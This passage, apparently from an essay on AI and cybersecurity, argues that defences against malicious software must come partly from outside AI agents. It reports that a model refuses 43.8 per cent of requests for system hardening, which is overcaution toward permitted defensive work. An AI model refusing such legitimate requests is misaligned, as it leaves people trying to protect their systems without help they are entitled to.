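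Other protection has to come from outside the agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, stresses in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that society needs its own measures to complement technical safeguards. Malicious software has no equivalent of DNA order screening, so potential victims have to defend themselves. They can repair flaws, limit what any one program may do and keep backups. Many would like an AI agent's help with this work, which is harder to get from a model that refuses 43.8 per cent of requests for system hardening.
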